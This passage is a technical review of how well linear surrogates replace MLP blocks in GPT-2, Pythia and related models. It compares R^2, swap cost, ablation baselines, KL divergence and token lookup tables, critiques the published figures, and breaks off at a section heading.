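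The two sources disagree about the origin. Ran-Milo and colleagues trace outliers in coordinates 138, 378 and 447 to the first MLP, block 0. However, they identified these coordinates by comparing them with the rest of the same vector, which they calculated without normalisation. Block 0 may start the pattern, with block 2 adding most of the magnitude. This fits Whipp's results, in which the effective rank falls from 202 at block 0 to 1 at blocks 1 and 2.

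The sizes are also about right. If a coordinate of the block's output is 3,000 at one position in 128 and near zero elsewhere, its variance is

$$3{,}000^2 \times \frac{1}{128} \times \frac{127}{128} \approx 70{,}000$$

With a total score of 0.996, the unexplained variance would then be about 280, or 0.36 per coordinate, which gives a root mean squared error of 0.6. Whipp reports errors of 0.34 for block 1 and 1.47 for block 10, so 0.6 is plausible for block 2.

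The low cosine of block 1 is further indirect evidence that the large variance comes from a few tokens. Suppose instead that one coordinate followed a normal distribution across all tokens, with 10,000 times the variance of the others, and that the surrogate predicted it perfectly. This coordinate would dominate the output at most tokens, and the average cosine would be about 0.88, well above the measured 0.65. This counts against Whipp's own explanation, which connects the outlier to "outlier features", coordinates that are large at many tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of them coincided with a massive activation.

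#### Why a linear map would fit them

A linear map can fit massive activations well even if the block computes them nonlinearly. Once a massive activation is in the stream, it determines most of the normalised vector at that token. Sun, Chen and colleagues show that the normalised vectors of such tokens become extremely similar. For the coordinate in question, the surrogate then only has to output one large value for a tight cluster of first positions and values near zero for all other tokens. Any single input direction is enough if it separates the first positions from the other tokens and the other tokens vary little along it. This would explain the effective rank of 1.

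Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that the MLP blocks that produce massive activations in Llama 2 7B are in fact strongly nonlinear for those coordinates. The output in such a coordinate is approximately

$$\lambda\,(s \cdot x)^2$$

where $s$ is a fixed direction and $\lambda$ is a very large number. If an input points along $s$, the block squares its projection and amplifies the result. A surrogate could still score close to 1 on such a block, since only a few nearly identical inputs produce large outputs.

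#### Other models and a direct test

The locations of the other low-rank blocks partly support this explanation. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that one or two early blocks in Llama and Qwen models write the massive activations, and one or a few late blocks cancel them with values of opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the MLPs of the second and second-to-last layers do this, respectively. Whipp lists block 3, an early block, and block 11, the last, as low-rank in both Pythia-160m and llama-160m. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues found massive activations across the Pythia family, mainly in the middle layers, although they are weaker in the small models. However, Whipp does not list GPT-2's last block, even though GPT-2's massive activations also disappear by the end.

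The explanation for GPT-2's block 2 remains a hypothesis, because none of these studies measured how much of Whipp's score comes from the first position. A researcher could test it by removing the first position of every sequence from both the fitting and test tokens, then fitting and scoring the surrogate again. If the hypothesis is right, the total score of block 2 should fall far below 0.996 and its effective rank should rise. If the score hardly changes, the large variance must come from other tokens.

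In models such as LLaMA2-7B, massive activations also occur at the first full stop or line break, so removing first positions would not remove them all. It would be better to report each token's share of the total variance and to score the tokens with the largest shares separately.

### Scores that are hard to trust

Block 10's place in GPT-2's profile is uncertain because its scores range from 0.43 in the five-piece test to 0.74 in the larger run. At 0.43 it would resemble the nonlinear blocks in the middle of the model, and at 0.74 it would be more linear than the last block.

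Changing only the test tokens could produce differences this large. With the same total squared error, the score would rise from 0.43 to the main survey's 0.67 if the output variance were 1.7 times as large. A few more large, well-predicted outputs among the test tokens would be enough to raise the variance that much. Whipp doesn't report scores by token or position for this block, so we can't tell whether this happened.

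In Whipp's side check on TinyLlama, which has SwiGLU blocks, the total scores for one early and one deep block were only 0.04 to 0.07. The median per-coordinate scores were −0.02 and −0.21, so for a typical coordinate in the deep block, the surrogate did worse than predicting that coordinate's average. A small two-layer network with a GELU between the layers reached 0.09 and 0.25 on the same blocks. Whipp treats the scores as only a rough indication, but takes them to confirm that large SwiGLU blocks are very hard to replace with a single simple layer.

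Small samples may account for part of this. TinyLlama has 2,048 input dimensions, and Whipp doesn't give a separate token count for it. If he fitted on about 12,000 tokens, as in the main survey, then by the sample-size formula a total of 0.05 would correspond to a true score of about 0.21, and a coordinate that no linear map could predict would score −0.21, the median he reports for the deep block. With 24,000 fitting tokens, the true total would be about 0.13.

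The corrected scores would still be lower than any in the main survey. But they come from two blocks of one model, and establishing how linear those blocks are would require a fit on a few hundred thousand tokens.

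## Measuring the loss when the surrogate replaces the block

$R^2$ weights all squared error equally, whether or not the rest of the model is sensitive to it. A swap test replaces the block with the surrogate and measures how the errors affect the model's predictions. The result depends on both how well the surrogate fits and how much the model's predictions depend on the block. Separating these two factors requires an ablation.

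### The swap test

The test uses documents that the researcher kept out of the fit:

1. Run the original model and save the loss at every token position.
2. Put $Wx + b$ in place of one MLP block at all positions, leave every other weight unchanged, and run the same documents again.
3. Subtract the losses position by position and average the differences. This average is the swap cost in nats.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with an ablation, such as the block's average output, in place of the surrogate.

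When only one block is replaced, nothing before it changes, so the surrogate receives exactly the inputs the block would have received. All the extra loss comes from errors in the surrogate's output and from the way later layers respond to them. Running the original and modified models on the same tokens removes most of the noise from the comparison, because the loss varies by several nats from token to token, while a swap often changes the average by a few hundredths of a nat. Balogh computes the model's output scores in double precision when he compares losses token by token, which keeps rounding errors out of such small differences.

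### Loss recovered

Loss recovered is the share of the ablation's damage that the surrogate avoids:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{surrogate}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

The measure is 1 if the surrogate does as well as the block and 0 if it does no better than the ablation. It is common in work on sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild a model's activations from a small number of features. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) and *SAEBench* (2025) both define it with zero ablation, which sets the activations to zero.

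The choice of ablation can greatly change the score. Suppose the loss is 3.00 nats for the original model, 3.04 with the surrogate, 3.10 with mean ablation and 3.40 with zero ablation. Loss recovered is then 60% (0.06 of 0.10 nats) measured against mean ablation and 90% (0.36 of 0.40 nats) measured against zero ablation.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) shows that using zero ablation as the baseline can make a replacement look better than it is. Its largest autoencoder, inserted into GPT-4, recovered 98.2% of the loss by this measure, but the resulting model predicted text only about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. That baseline zeroes the residual stream, which is much more destructive than zeroing only what one MLP block adds to it, but zero ablation can inflate a surrogate's score in the same way.

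Mean ablation is the natural baseline for a linear surrogate because it is itself a linear surrogate, with $W = 0$ and $b = \bar y$. Its $R^2$ on the fitting tokens is 0, so using it as the baseline makes $R^2$ and loss recovered both 0 for the same surrogate.

Even mean ablation can overstate how much a model depends on a block. Li and Janson (2024) note in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that replacing a block's output deletes information about the input and may also give later layers false information, by resembling the output for some other input. They call the second effect spoofing. To reduce it, they search for the constant that gives the lowest expected loss. No other replacement that ignores the input can have a lower expected loss, because the expected loss of a random replacement is an average of the losses for different constants, which can't be below the lowest of them.

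They tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences that the model completes with one of two names. For the median component (an attention head or an MLP block), the best constant increased the loss by 11.1% as much as zero ablation did and 33.0% as much as mean ablation did. If the second ratio held in the example above, the best constant would give a loss of 3.033, which is better than the surrogate's 3.04. This is possible because least squares fits $b$ to minimise squared error, not the model's loss. The ratios come from one narrow task and may be quite different on ordinary text.

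Mean ablation can raise perplexity more than skipping the block does. Salfati found that skipping the last MLP block of Mistral 7B raised perplexity by 3.05 points, while replacing its output with the average raised it by 4.51. Massive activations could cause this by distorting the average. A value of −1,000 at one position in 256 shifts the average by about −4, and mean ablation adds that shift at every position. Leaving the first positions out of the average would test this explanation.

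Zero and mean ablation also disagree more in GPT-2 than in most models. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated selected units and measured the drop in accuracy on grammar tests. Across those tests, the drops from zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.54 in GPT-2 and at least 0.988 in five other model families. GPT-2's average activations are often far from zero, while those of the other five families are very close to it. Since both main studies of linear surrogates rely on GPT-2, the choice of baseline matters more than usual for them.

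### A cheap swap or an unimportant block

If swapping in the surrogate raises the loss by 0.02 nats, how good that is depends on how much mean-ablating the block raises it. If mean ablation raises the loss by 1 nat, the surrogate recovers 98% of that increase. If mean ablation raises it by only 0.025 nats, the surrogate recovers 20%, and the swap adds little loss mainly because the block has little effect on the loss. Neither Balogh nor Whipp reports the increase from ablating any MLP block, so readers can't calculate loss recovered from their swap results.

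Other studies suggest that this is a real problem. Razzhigaev and colleagues report that approximating some layers linearly hardly changes the loss, but also that removing some layers hardly changes it. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) deleted whole layers of GPT-2 Medium, including the attention block. Deleting layer 5, 13 or 15 raised perplexity by only 5.1% to 6.5%, which corresponds to a loss increase of 0.050 to 0.063 nats. Balogh's surrogates for the MLP blocks of layers 2 to 15 raised perplexity by 1.6% to 2.5%, or the loss by 0.016 to 0.025 nats. Deleting a whole layer therefore raises the loss only about two to four times as much as making its MLP block linear. If deleting the MLP block alone raised the loss by 0.04 nats, the surrogates would recover 38% to 60% of that increase.

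This makes it hard to accept Balogh's claim that at middle layers the linear approximation captures more than 96% of the MLP's effect. He doesn't derive the figure, but he seems to have subtracted a perplexity increase of under 4% from 100%. By the same arithmetic, a model without layer 5 would keep about 94% of that layer's effect.

Salfati replaced the whole last layer of Mistral 7B with a linear map, which raised perplexity by 1.71 points. From a starting perplexity of 11.3, which he gives for the same model in another test, that is an increase in loss of roughly 0.14 nats. Skipping only the layer's MLP block raises the loss by 0.24 nats, and replacing the block's output with its average raises it by 0.34. The linear map therefore avoids roughly 41% of the first increase and 58% of the second. The true shares are probably higher, since the map also replaced the attention block. But the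 map's $R^2$ was 0.93, which might lead a reader to expect a much smaller increase in loss.

A block's importance could also explain how the increase in loss from replacing it varies with depth. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark deleted one layer at a time from GPT-2 and Pythia models and measured the effect on a million tokens. Deleting the first layer was catastrophic, while deleting the middle layers did the least harm. Balogh finds a similar pattern when replacing blocks in Pythia-2.8B with linear surrogates, and concludes that the first and last layers need nonlinearity most. The deletion results suggest a simpler possibility, that errors in the first and last layers do more harm whether or not the blocks there are less linear.

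In a few blocks, such as GPT-2's first MLP block, the surrogate clearly supplies most of what the block contributes to the model's predictions. When Salfati rounded this block's weights to two bits, the predictions shifted by 1.1 nats of KL divergence. Replacing the block with Whipp's surrogate raises perplexity by only 2.6 points, equivalent to a 0.04-nat increase in loss. Coarse rounding is not an ablation and may do more harm than replacing the block's output with a constant, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the linear map supplies most of the block's contribution.

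### Balogh's costs for single layers

Balogh fits each surrogate on 10,000 tokens. He tests on 12,000 tokens in a related experiment and measures the baseline perplexities on tokens 30,000 to 80,000 of his text, but doesn't separately state how many tokens he uses to test single-layer replacements. The following table lists the layers with the lowest and highest perplexity after replacement in each model.

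| Model | Layers tested | Cheapest | In nats | Most expensive | In nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 23 of 24 | 1.6% (layer 8) | 0.016 | 12.3% (layer 23) | 0.116 |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 of 36 | 0.38% (layer 5) | 0.004 | 3.7% (layer 31) | 0.036 |
| Pythia-160M | 5 of 12 | 8.6% (layer 5) | 0.083 | 117.9% (layer 2) | 0.779 |
| Pythia-410M | 6 of 24 | 3.1% (layer 12) | 0.031 | 28.6% (layer 6) | 0.252 |
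| Pythia-1B | 6 of 16 | 7.4% (layer 6) | 0.071 | 31.7% (layer 2) | 0.275 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 of 32 | 1.9% (layer 10) | 0.019 | 513% (layer 0) | 1.814 |

In GPT-2 Large, replacing any single MLP block with its linear surrogate raises perplexity by no more than 3.7%. In Pythia-2.8B, the increase is less than 4% for each of layers 7 to 15, but replacing the first MLP block raises perplexity from 17.7 to about 109.

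These results don't fully support two of the paper's general statements. Balogh writes that every model has middle layers where replacing the block degrades performance by under 4%, but the smallest degradations he measured in Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B were 8.6% and 7.4%. He also writes that replacing the first layer's block is catastrophic across model sizes. However, his list of tested layers for GPT-2 Medium omits layer 0, and in GPT-2 Large the degradation at that layer is only 1.8%.

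Even the swaps that raise the loss only slightly have a practical effect. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) estimates that a rise of 0.05 nats corresponds to using a model with 93 million parameters instead of 117 million, a reduction of about a fifth. On that scale, a rise of 0.02 nats would correspond to a model roughly 8% smaller, but replacing one MLP block of GPT-2 Medium removes only about 2% of its parameters. The comparison is very rough, because the estimate is for a model smaller than GPT-2 Medium and assumes that the 93-million-parameter model is trained from scratch.

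### When $R^2$ and swap cost disagree

For each block, Whipp measured both $R^2$ and the increase in loss when the surrogate replaces the block. He shows most of the increases only in a graph, but his text includes enough numbers to compare several blocks. The conversions to nats use his baseline perplexities, which he doesn't give for Pythia-160m.

| Block | $R^2$ | Perplexity increase | In nats |
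|---|---|---|---|
| llama-160m, 0 | 0.96 | 76 | 1.05 |
| llama-160m, 3 | 0.98 | 40 | 0.68 |
| llama-160m, 1 | 0.47 | 19 | 0.38 |
| llama-160m, 10 | 0.56 | 8.8 | 0.19 |
| GPT-2, 0 | 0.79 | 2.6 | 0.04 |
| GPT-2, 1 | 0.95 | 1.1 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2, 10 | 0.67 | 5.5 | 0.08 |
| Pythia-160m, 0 | 0.92 | 52 | |
| Pythia-160m, 1 | 0.45 | 63 | |
| Pythia-160m, 10 | 0.86 | 12 | |

In llama-160m, the surrogates that fit their blocks better generally raise the model's loss more. The surrogate for block 0 explains 96% of the output variance but more than doubles the model's perplexity. The surrogate for block 10 explains only 56% and raises the loss, in nats, by less than a fifth as much. Whipp found the same disagreement between fit and loss on *Moby-Dick*, where the surrogates for blocks 0 and 3 score 0.95 and 0.98, and replacing the blocks adds 72 and 57 points respectively.

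The two blocks tested in TinyLlama have the lowest scores, between 0.04 and 0.07. Replacing them raised perplexity by 2.9 to 5.1 points from a baseline of 19.8, which is a loss increase of 0.14 to 0.23 nats. A surrogate with so low a score predicts little more than the average output, so this replacement is close to a mean ablation. The increase in loss is fairly small, but that is probably due mostly to the rest of the model rather than to the surrogates.

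$R^2$ and the effect of replacing blocks also disagree about which model family is more linear. Balogh concludes that GPT-2's MLP blocks are more linear than Pythia's because performance drops less when linear surrogates replace them. Whipp's average $R^2$ suggests the opposite, at 0.57 for the smallest GPT-2 and 0.79 for Pythia-160m. The two measures also disagree within a single study at block 10, where Pythia's block has the higher $R^2$ but replacing it adds more than twice as many points of perplexity as replacing GPT-2's.

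A difference in robustness would reconcile these results. Lad and colleagues found that deleting layers also harms GPT-2 less than Pythia. They suspect this is because OpenAI trained GPT-2 with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy, and because each GPT-2 layer has fewer parameters than a layer of the Pythia models they tested. If they are right, GPT-2's loss rises only slightly after a swap partly because the model is robust to errors, and Balogh's comparison doesn't establish which family is more linear.

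Fitting on more tokens can also lower $R^2$ while making the surrogate a better replacement for the block. In Whipp's larger run on block 1 of llama-160m, $R^2$ fell from 0.47 to 0.40, but the performance lost by swapping in the surrogate also fell, from 19 points to 16. The two $R^2$ values were probably measured on different held-out tokens, so the lower score doesn't necessarily mean the map is worse.

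### Why a small error can be expensive

Let $e$ be the surrogate's error at one position. For small errors, the average change in the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence, is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^\top F e\big]$$

where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the predictions are to the block's output in each direction. The squared error is $\mathbb{E}[e^\top e]$, which treats all directions as equally sensitive, and $R^2$ then divides it by the variance of the output.

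Because $R^2$ measures squared error relative to the variance of the block's output, two surrogates with the same $R^2$ can increase the loss by very different amounts. Suppose one block's output has a variance of 100, another's has a variance of 1, and both surrogates have an $R^2$ of 0.96. Their squared errors are 4 and 0.04. If the loss is equally sensitive to errors in both blocks, replacing the first block increases it a hundred times as much as replacing the second.

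The direction of the error also matters, because later layers may depend on coordinates that contribute little to the total variance, and a surrogate can score well without predicting them. In block 0 of llama-160m, Whipp added a small number of products of input directions to the linear map. $R^2$ rose by only 0.002, but the damage from the replacement fell from 76 points to 43, a reduction of almost a third when measured in nats.

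Salfati tested the importance of low-variance directions in GPT-2 by discarding them from the residual stream. In blocks 3 to 8 he kept only the directions with the highest variance:

| Directions kept | Share of variance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 768 (all) | 100% | 47 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |

Discarding a thousandth of the residual stream's variance tripled the perplexity. This test is harsher than replacing a block with a surrogate because it alters the whole stream in several blocks, so its results don't predict how much a surrogate with an $R^2$ of 0.95 would raise the loss. But it shows that a small share of the variance can contain information the model needs. In GPT-2, two directions account for 90% of the stream's variance after block 3. Massive activations at the first position probably explain much of this, which would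 leave most of the information about ordinary tokens in the remaining 10%.

An error also stays in the residual stream and changes the input to every later block, and attention blocks can carry it to later positions. Each later layer turns a small error $e$ into approximately $(I + J)e$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of what that layer adds to the stream. If each layer made the error 5% larger, it would grow by a factor of 1.7 over 11 layers and 4.5 over 31. An error in the last MLP block passes through only the final normalisation and the output matrix.

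Growth of this kind would help explain why replacing blocks 0 and 3 of llama-160m raises the loss so much. It can't be a general rule about depth, though, because replacing GPT-2's early blocks raises the loss only a little, and the last layer of GPT-2 Medium raises it the most of those Balogh tested. Later layers can also dampen an error or compensate for it.

### A few tokens with most of the damage

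An average change in loss can hide large differences between tokens. At layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, Balogh reports a median change of 0.003 nats and a 95th percentile of 0.45. The surrogate either lowers the loss or raises it by less than 0.003 nats on half of the tokens, but it raises the loss by at least 0.45 nats on one token in twenty.

These two numbers reveal more when combined with the average. The worst 5% of tokens alone contribute at least

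$$0.05 \times 0.45 = 0.0225 \text{ nats}$$

to the average cost. Balogh puts that average between 0.016 and 0.025 nats for layers 2 to 15, so the worst 5% account for nearly all of it or more. On the other 95%, increases and decreases in loss must roughly cancel, which means that the surrogate improves the prediction for many tokens.

The spread also limits the precision of the measured increase in loss. It implies a standard deviation of at least 0.10 nats per token, so an average over 12,000 tokens has a standard error of at least 0.0009. Balogh's tables have no error bars, but this standard error means that differences in perplexity of less than about 0.2% could be noise. Correlation between neighbouring tokens makes the real uncertainty larger.

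Balogh takes the near-zero changes to mean that about 90% of MLP computations are nearly linear. But the loss may also stay the same because the prediction doesn't depend on the block. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026) shows how much that dependence can vary. It sorts tokens by how many of seven selected neurons agree, then sets the layer 11 MLP's output to zero. Perplexity rises by 10.1% for tokens on which all seven agree and by 43.3% for tokens on which none do. A surrogate could therefore appear accurate on tokens whose predictions hardly depend on the block and still fail on tokens whose predictions do. Grouping tokens by how much ablation raises their loss, then calculating loss recovered for each group, would reveal this.

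If the surrogate runs at every position, as Balogh's description suggests, attention can carry the surrogate's errors to later tokens. A large increase in loss at one token may then come from an error several tokens earlier, so it doesn't show that the block's computation at that token was nonlinear.

#### KL divergence

The change in loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. KL divergence compares the whole distributions. With $p$ for the original model's probabilities and $q$ for those after the swap, it is

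$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

where the sum runs over all tokens $v$ in the vocabulary. This is how much the loss would rise on average if the original model's probabilities were exactly right. It is never negative, so improvements on some tokens can't cancel damage on others.

Average loss and KL divergence can lead to different conclusions when the original model is wrong about the text. Suppose the model gives a word a probability of 0.9 in contexts where that word follows 70% of the time and only one other word is possible. A surrogate that lowers the probability to 0.5 reduces the average loss from 0.76 to 0.69 nats, but its KL divergence from the original model is 0.37 nats. The surrogate is therefore slightly better than the block as measured by loss, even though the KL divergence shows that it imitates the block poorly.

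Average KL can hide outliers too. When Garcia copied weights between layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2 Medium, the average KL over 100 prompts was 0.036 nats, but the maximum was 0.25. Lad and colleagues also report how often the model's most likely next token stays the same, which is easier to interpret than a KL value.

For each block, a useful report of a swap test would contain:

- the original loss and the swap cost in nats, with an interval from resampling whole documents;
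- the cost of both mean and zero ablation on the same tokens, and the loss recovered against each;
- the median, 95th and 99th percentiles of the change in loss, along with its average;
- the average and 95th percentile of the KL divergence, and the share of positions where the most likely next token is unchanged.

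## Comparison with predictors that see only the token

A linear surrogate can score well by using little more than the identity of the current token. The token's embedding is part of the residual stream, so a block whose output depended only on the current token might still look fairly linear. A token table, which predicts the block's average output for the current token regardless of context, measures how much of the output the token explains. Neither Balogh nor Whipp compares a surrogate with such a table, so their scores don't show how much of the fit depends on context.

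### Building the table

For each token $t$, a researcher averages the block's output over the $n_t$ places where the token occurs in the fitting documents. An average of one or two outputs is unreliable, so it helps to pull rare tokens towards the overall average $\bar y$:

$$m_t = \frac{n_t\,\bar y_t + k\,\bar y}{n_t + k}$$

Here $\bar y_t$ is the token's own average and $m_t$ is its row in the table. The best $k$ is chosen using validation documents, and a reasonable starting value is the variance of outputs within a token divided by the variance between token averages. If $k = 4$, a token seen once gets 20% of its row from its own output, and a token seen 16 times gets 80%. A token that never occurred has $n_t = 0$, so its row is $\bar y$.

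Many tokens in the vocabulary will need this fallback. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* reports that 500,000 tokens of WikiText-103 contain only 50.4% of GPT-2's vocabulary. The missing tokens are rare, though, so they affect few positions. *Sharp Models on Dull Hardware* (2017) stored part of a translation model's first layer in a table and found that the 8,000 most frequent words covered at least 95% of the text.

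As with the linear map, the test documents must be new, because an article about a ship repeats the ship's name in similar contexts.

GPT-2 also needs a separate row for the first position, where a massive activation reaches about 3,000 in one coordinate, whatever the token. If a token occurs 20 times in the fitting text, once at the start of a sequence, that one occurrence could add about 150 to the token's average in that coordinate, in the block that writes the activation.

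### The token's share of the variance

The law of total variance splits the output variance into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid t]\big)}_{\text{between tokens}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid t)\big]}_{\text{within tokens}}$$

with variances summed over output coordinates. The first part divided by the total is the highest $R^2$ that any predictor based on the current token alone can reach. (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, use the same law for a different quantity, the layers at which a sparse autoencoder's features are active.)

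Estimating this share from the fitting tokens gives too high a number, because each average partly fits the noise in its own sample. Suppose the output is pure noise and the sample has 15,000 tokens of 3,000 types. The expected in-sample $R^2$ is

$$\frac{3{,}000 - 1}{15{,}000 - 1} \approx 0.20$$

although the true share is zero. On new documents the same table, without shrinkage, would score below zero, possibly as low as about −0.2. A linear map with 768 inputs would reach only 0.05 in-sample on the same noise, so comparing the two on their fitting tokens favours the table.

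If outputs vary equally within every token, a simple correction removes the bias. With $K$ token types and $n$ tokens,

$$R^2_{\text{corrected}} = 1 - (1 - R^2)\,\frac{n-1}{n-K}$$

In this sample an apparent share of 0.50 becomes 0.375. Real tokens don't vary equally, so a held-out score with shrinkage is safer.

### Fitting the table and the linear map together

Separate scores for the table and the surrogate don't show whether they explain the same variance. A joint model does:

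$$\hat y = Wx + b + c_t$$

where $c_t$ is a correction for token $t$. A researcher can fit it by minimising the squared error plus $k$ times the sum of the squared corrections:

1. Set every $c_t$ to zero and fit $W$ and $b$ by least squares.
2. Average $y - Wx - b$ over each token's occurrences and multiply by $n_t/(n_t+k)$ to get the new $c_t$.
3. Refit $W$ and $b$ to $y - c_t$, and repeat from step 2 until the total stops falling.

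A token missing from the fitting text keeps a correction of zero, so the model falls back on the linear map.

The report should give held-out scores for the table alone, the linear map alone and the joint model. Suppose these are 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80. Adding the table to the linear map then raises the score by 0.10, adding the linear map to the table raises it by 0.20, and either one alone can account for the remaining 0.50. The table leaves 0.40 unexplained, and the linear map accounts for half of that. This fraction is the best evidence that the map captures effects of context. If the joint model scored no higher than the table, the linear map would be only an approximate and much smaller version of the table.

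### Pythia's first block is a lookup

The first MLP block in Pythia shows how different the two kinds of predictor can be. Balogh describes the Pythia models as parallel, with rotary position encoding. This block therefore receives only the normalised embedding of the current token, and it gives the same output every time that token occurs.

Graef (2024), in *Transformer tricks*, uses this property to speed up models. He names Pythia, GPT-J and PaLM as parallel models whose first-layer MLP outputs one can compute in advance and store for each token. *CodeFuse-13B* (2023) describes a model with the same combination of parallel blocks and rotary encoding. A reader can easily check the property on a downloaded copy of Pythia by comparing the first MLP's outputs for the word "the" at several places in a text, which should agree up to rounding error.

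A researcher can build the table without any text by passing each embedding in the vocabulary through the normalisation and the block once and saving the result. The complete table has an $R^2$ of 1 and a swap cost of zero. It needs no shrinkage, because the variance within tokens is zero.

The table is large. With the 50,400 vocabulary entries that Graef lists for Pythia-6.9B, the sizes for Pythia-2.8B, where $d = 2{,}560$, are:

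| Predictor | Numbers stored | Work per token |
|---|---|---|
| Token table | 129 million | look up 2,560 numbers |
| Original block | 52 million | about 52 million multiplications |
| Linear surrogate | 6.6 million | about 6.6 million multiplications |

The table needs two and a half times as much memory as the block, but almost no computation. Graef puts the memory increase for Pythia-6.9B at 6% when the attention block's first projections are stored as well. The savings are small, at most about 3% for a 32-layer model, because the trick works only in the first layer.

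The linear surrogate does much worse than the table. For this block, Whipp's surrogate adds 52 points of perplexity in Pythia-160m despite an $R^2$ of 0.92, and Balogh's raises perplexity by 513% in Pythia-2.8B. A block can therefore depend only on the current token and still be hard to replace with a matrix. In Pythia-2.8B, the matrix must map tens of thousands of embeddings to the right outputs with only 6.6 million parameters, while the table has a separate row for each token.

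The complete table also offers an inexpensive way to find out whether Balogh's 513% is an artefact of his 10,000-token sample. With $p_t$ for the frequency of token $t$ in a large corpus, $x_t$ for its normalised embedding and $y_t$ for the block's output, the best linear map over the whole corpus is

$$W = \Big(\sum_t p_t\,(y_t - \bar y)(x_t - \bar x)^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_t p_t\,(x_t - \bar x)(x_t - \bar x)^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

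where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are frequency-weighted averages, and a tiny ridge penalty deals with the direction that LayerNorm removes. Estimating $p_t$ requires only counting tokens. Running the block on all 50,400 embeddings takes about $2.6 \times 10^{12}$ multiplications, roughly a thousandth of what it takes to run the full model on a million tokens. If the map from this fit still raised perplexity several-fold, the small sample couldn't be the explanation.

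### GPT-2's first block

GPT-2's first MLP also receives attention output and position information, so a token table for it can only be approximate. Graef notes that in serial models with rotary encoding one can store only the first layer's attention projections, and that even this is impossible in models like GPT-2, which add position vectors to the embedding.

Interpretability researchers sometimes treat GPT-2's first MLP as an extension of the embedding that mostly adds a fixed vector for each token. The results on linear surrogates neither confirm nor refute this. Whipp's surrogate has an $R^2$ of 0.79 and adds only 2.6 points of perplexity, but that score may come partly from the token and partly from the context. Lad and colleagues found that deleting the whole first layer is catastrophic, which is consistent with an extended embedding but also with any other important early computation.

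Scoring a token table on held-out text would test the idea. If it scored well above 0.79, the block would be closer to a lookup than to a linear map. A researcher could also build a second table from the weights by running the block on each token's embedding plus the average position vector and the average attention output. If this table scored about as well as the one fitted on text, the block's output for a token would depend mainly on the token's embedding and little on the attention output that usually accompanies it.

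### Models trained with token lookups

Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryLLM*, trained models in which every MLP block is a function of the token alone. Attention works as usual, but each MLP takes the token's embedding as input instead of the residual stream, and applies its own normalisation to it. After training, a lookup table indexed by token can replace each MLP exactly, as in Pythia's first layer.

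Their comparison after 50 billion training tokens gives an idea of how much the MLP blocks gain from context:

| Model | Total parameters | Parameters outside the tables | Perplexity on C4 (web text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 737 million | 737 million | 19.73 |
| MemoryLLM | 737 million | 245 million | 22.08 |
| Conventional | 265 million | 265 million | 23.19 |

At the same total size, removing context from all the MLP blocks raises the loss by 0.11 nats. This is a substantial increase, but the loss is still about 0.05 nats lower than that of the conventional model with 265 million parameters. These models adapted to the restriction during training, presumably by doing more of the contextual computation in attention, so the result doesn't show that a token table could replace the MLP blocks of a model trained normally.

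A hybrid version is closer to the joint fit described above. It splits each MLP into a token lookup and what Jaiswal and colleagues call a "linear dense module" that acts on the residual stream. In the smallest hybrid, this module has $d^2$ parameters, as many as the matrix of a linear surrogate. The gap to a conventional model shrinks as the module grows, and when the module has $3d^2$ parameters, the hybrid closely matches a conventional model of 1.2 billion parameters.

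These results don't establish that a linear map plus a lookup can replace an MLP. Several matrices multiplied together without an activation function are still one linear map, so a strictly linear module with $3d^2$ parameters can't represent more than one with $d^2$. Either the larger module includes something nonlinear or the extra matrices made training easier. The smallest hybrid is the fairer test of the idea, and it performs worse than the largest one.

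Jaiswal and colleagues also scaled down the output of every lookup in their one-billion-parameter model to see which test scores would fall. At half strength, accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 0.36 to 0.11. Accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell only from 0.70 to 0.68. They conclude that the lookups matter more for recalling knowledge than for reasoning. The PIQA result supports this, but Winogrande, another of their four reasoning tests, provides little evidence because the model scored only 0.52 on it at full strength, and guessing between its two answer options would score about 0.50.

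A lookup can also use some context. Tseng and De Sa (2026), in *L3*, store between one and 512 learned vectors for each token, and the residual stream determines how to mix them. They added one or two such layers to models with up to 2.6 billion active parameters, without removing any MLP blocks, and these models outperformed conventional ones that use the same amount of computation. Frequent tokens such as "then" received 512 vectors, while rare fragments such as "orm" received one. Allocating vectors by how often a token follows familiar sequences improved perplexity roughly twice as much as giving every token the same number.

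This suggests a stronger baseline for surrogates, a table with separate rows for the most common pairs of previous and current token. If the pair table explained much of what the token table misses, the context that matters would be mostly local. The pair table would need far more text because most pairs are rare. Pairs without enough data could use the row for the current token alone.

### Whether the token predicts where nonlinearity matters

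Balogh instead asks whether a token's identity predicts $\delta$, the rise in loss when the surrogate replaces the block at that token's position. He concludes that it doesn't, and calls any scheme for choosing between the block and the surrogate by token "a dead end". His evidence comes from a regression, a test on new text and a comparison of classifiers, all on GPT-2 Medium.

#### The regression

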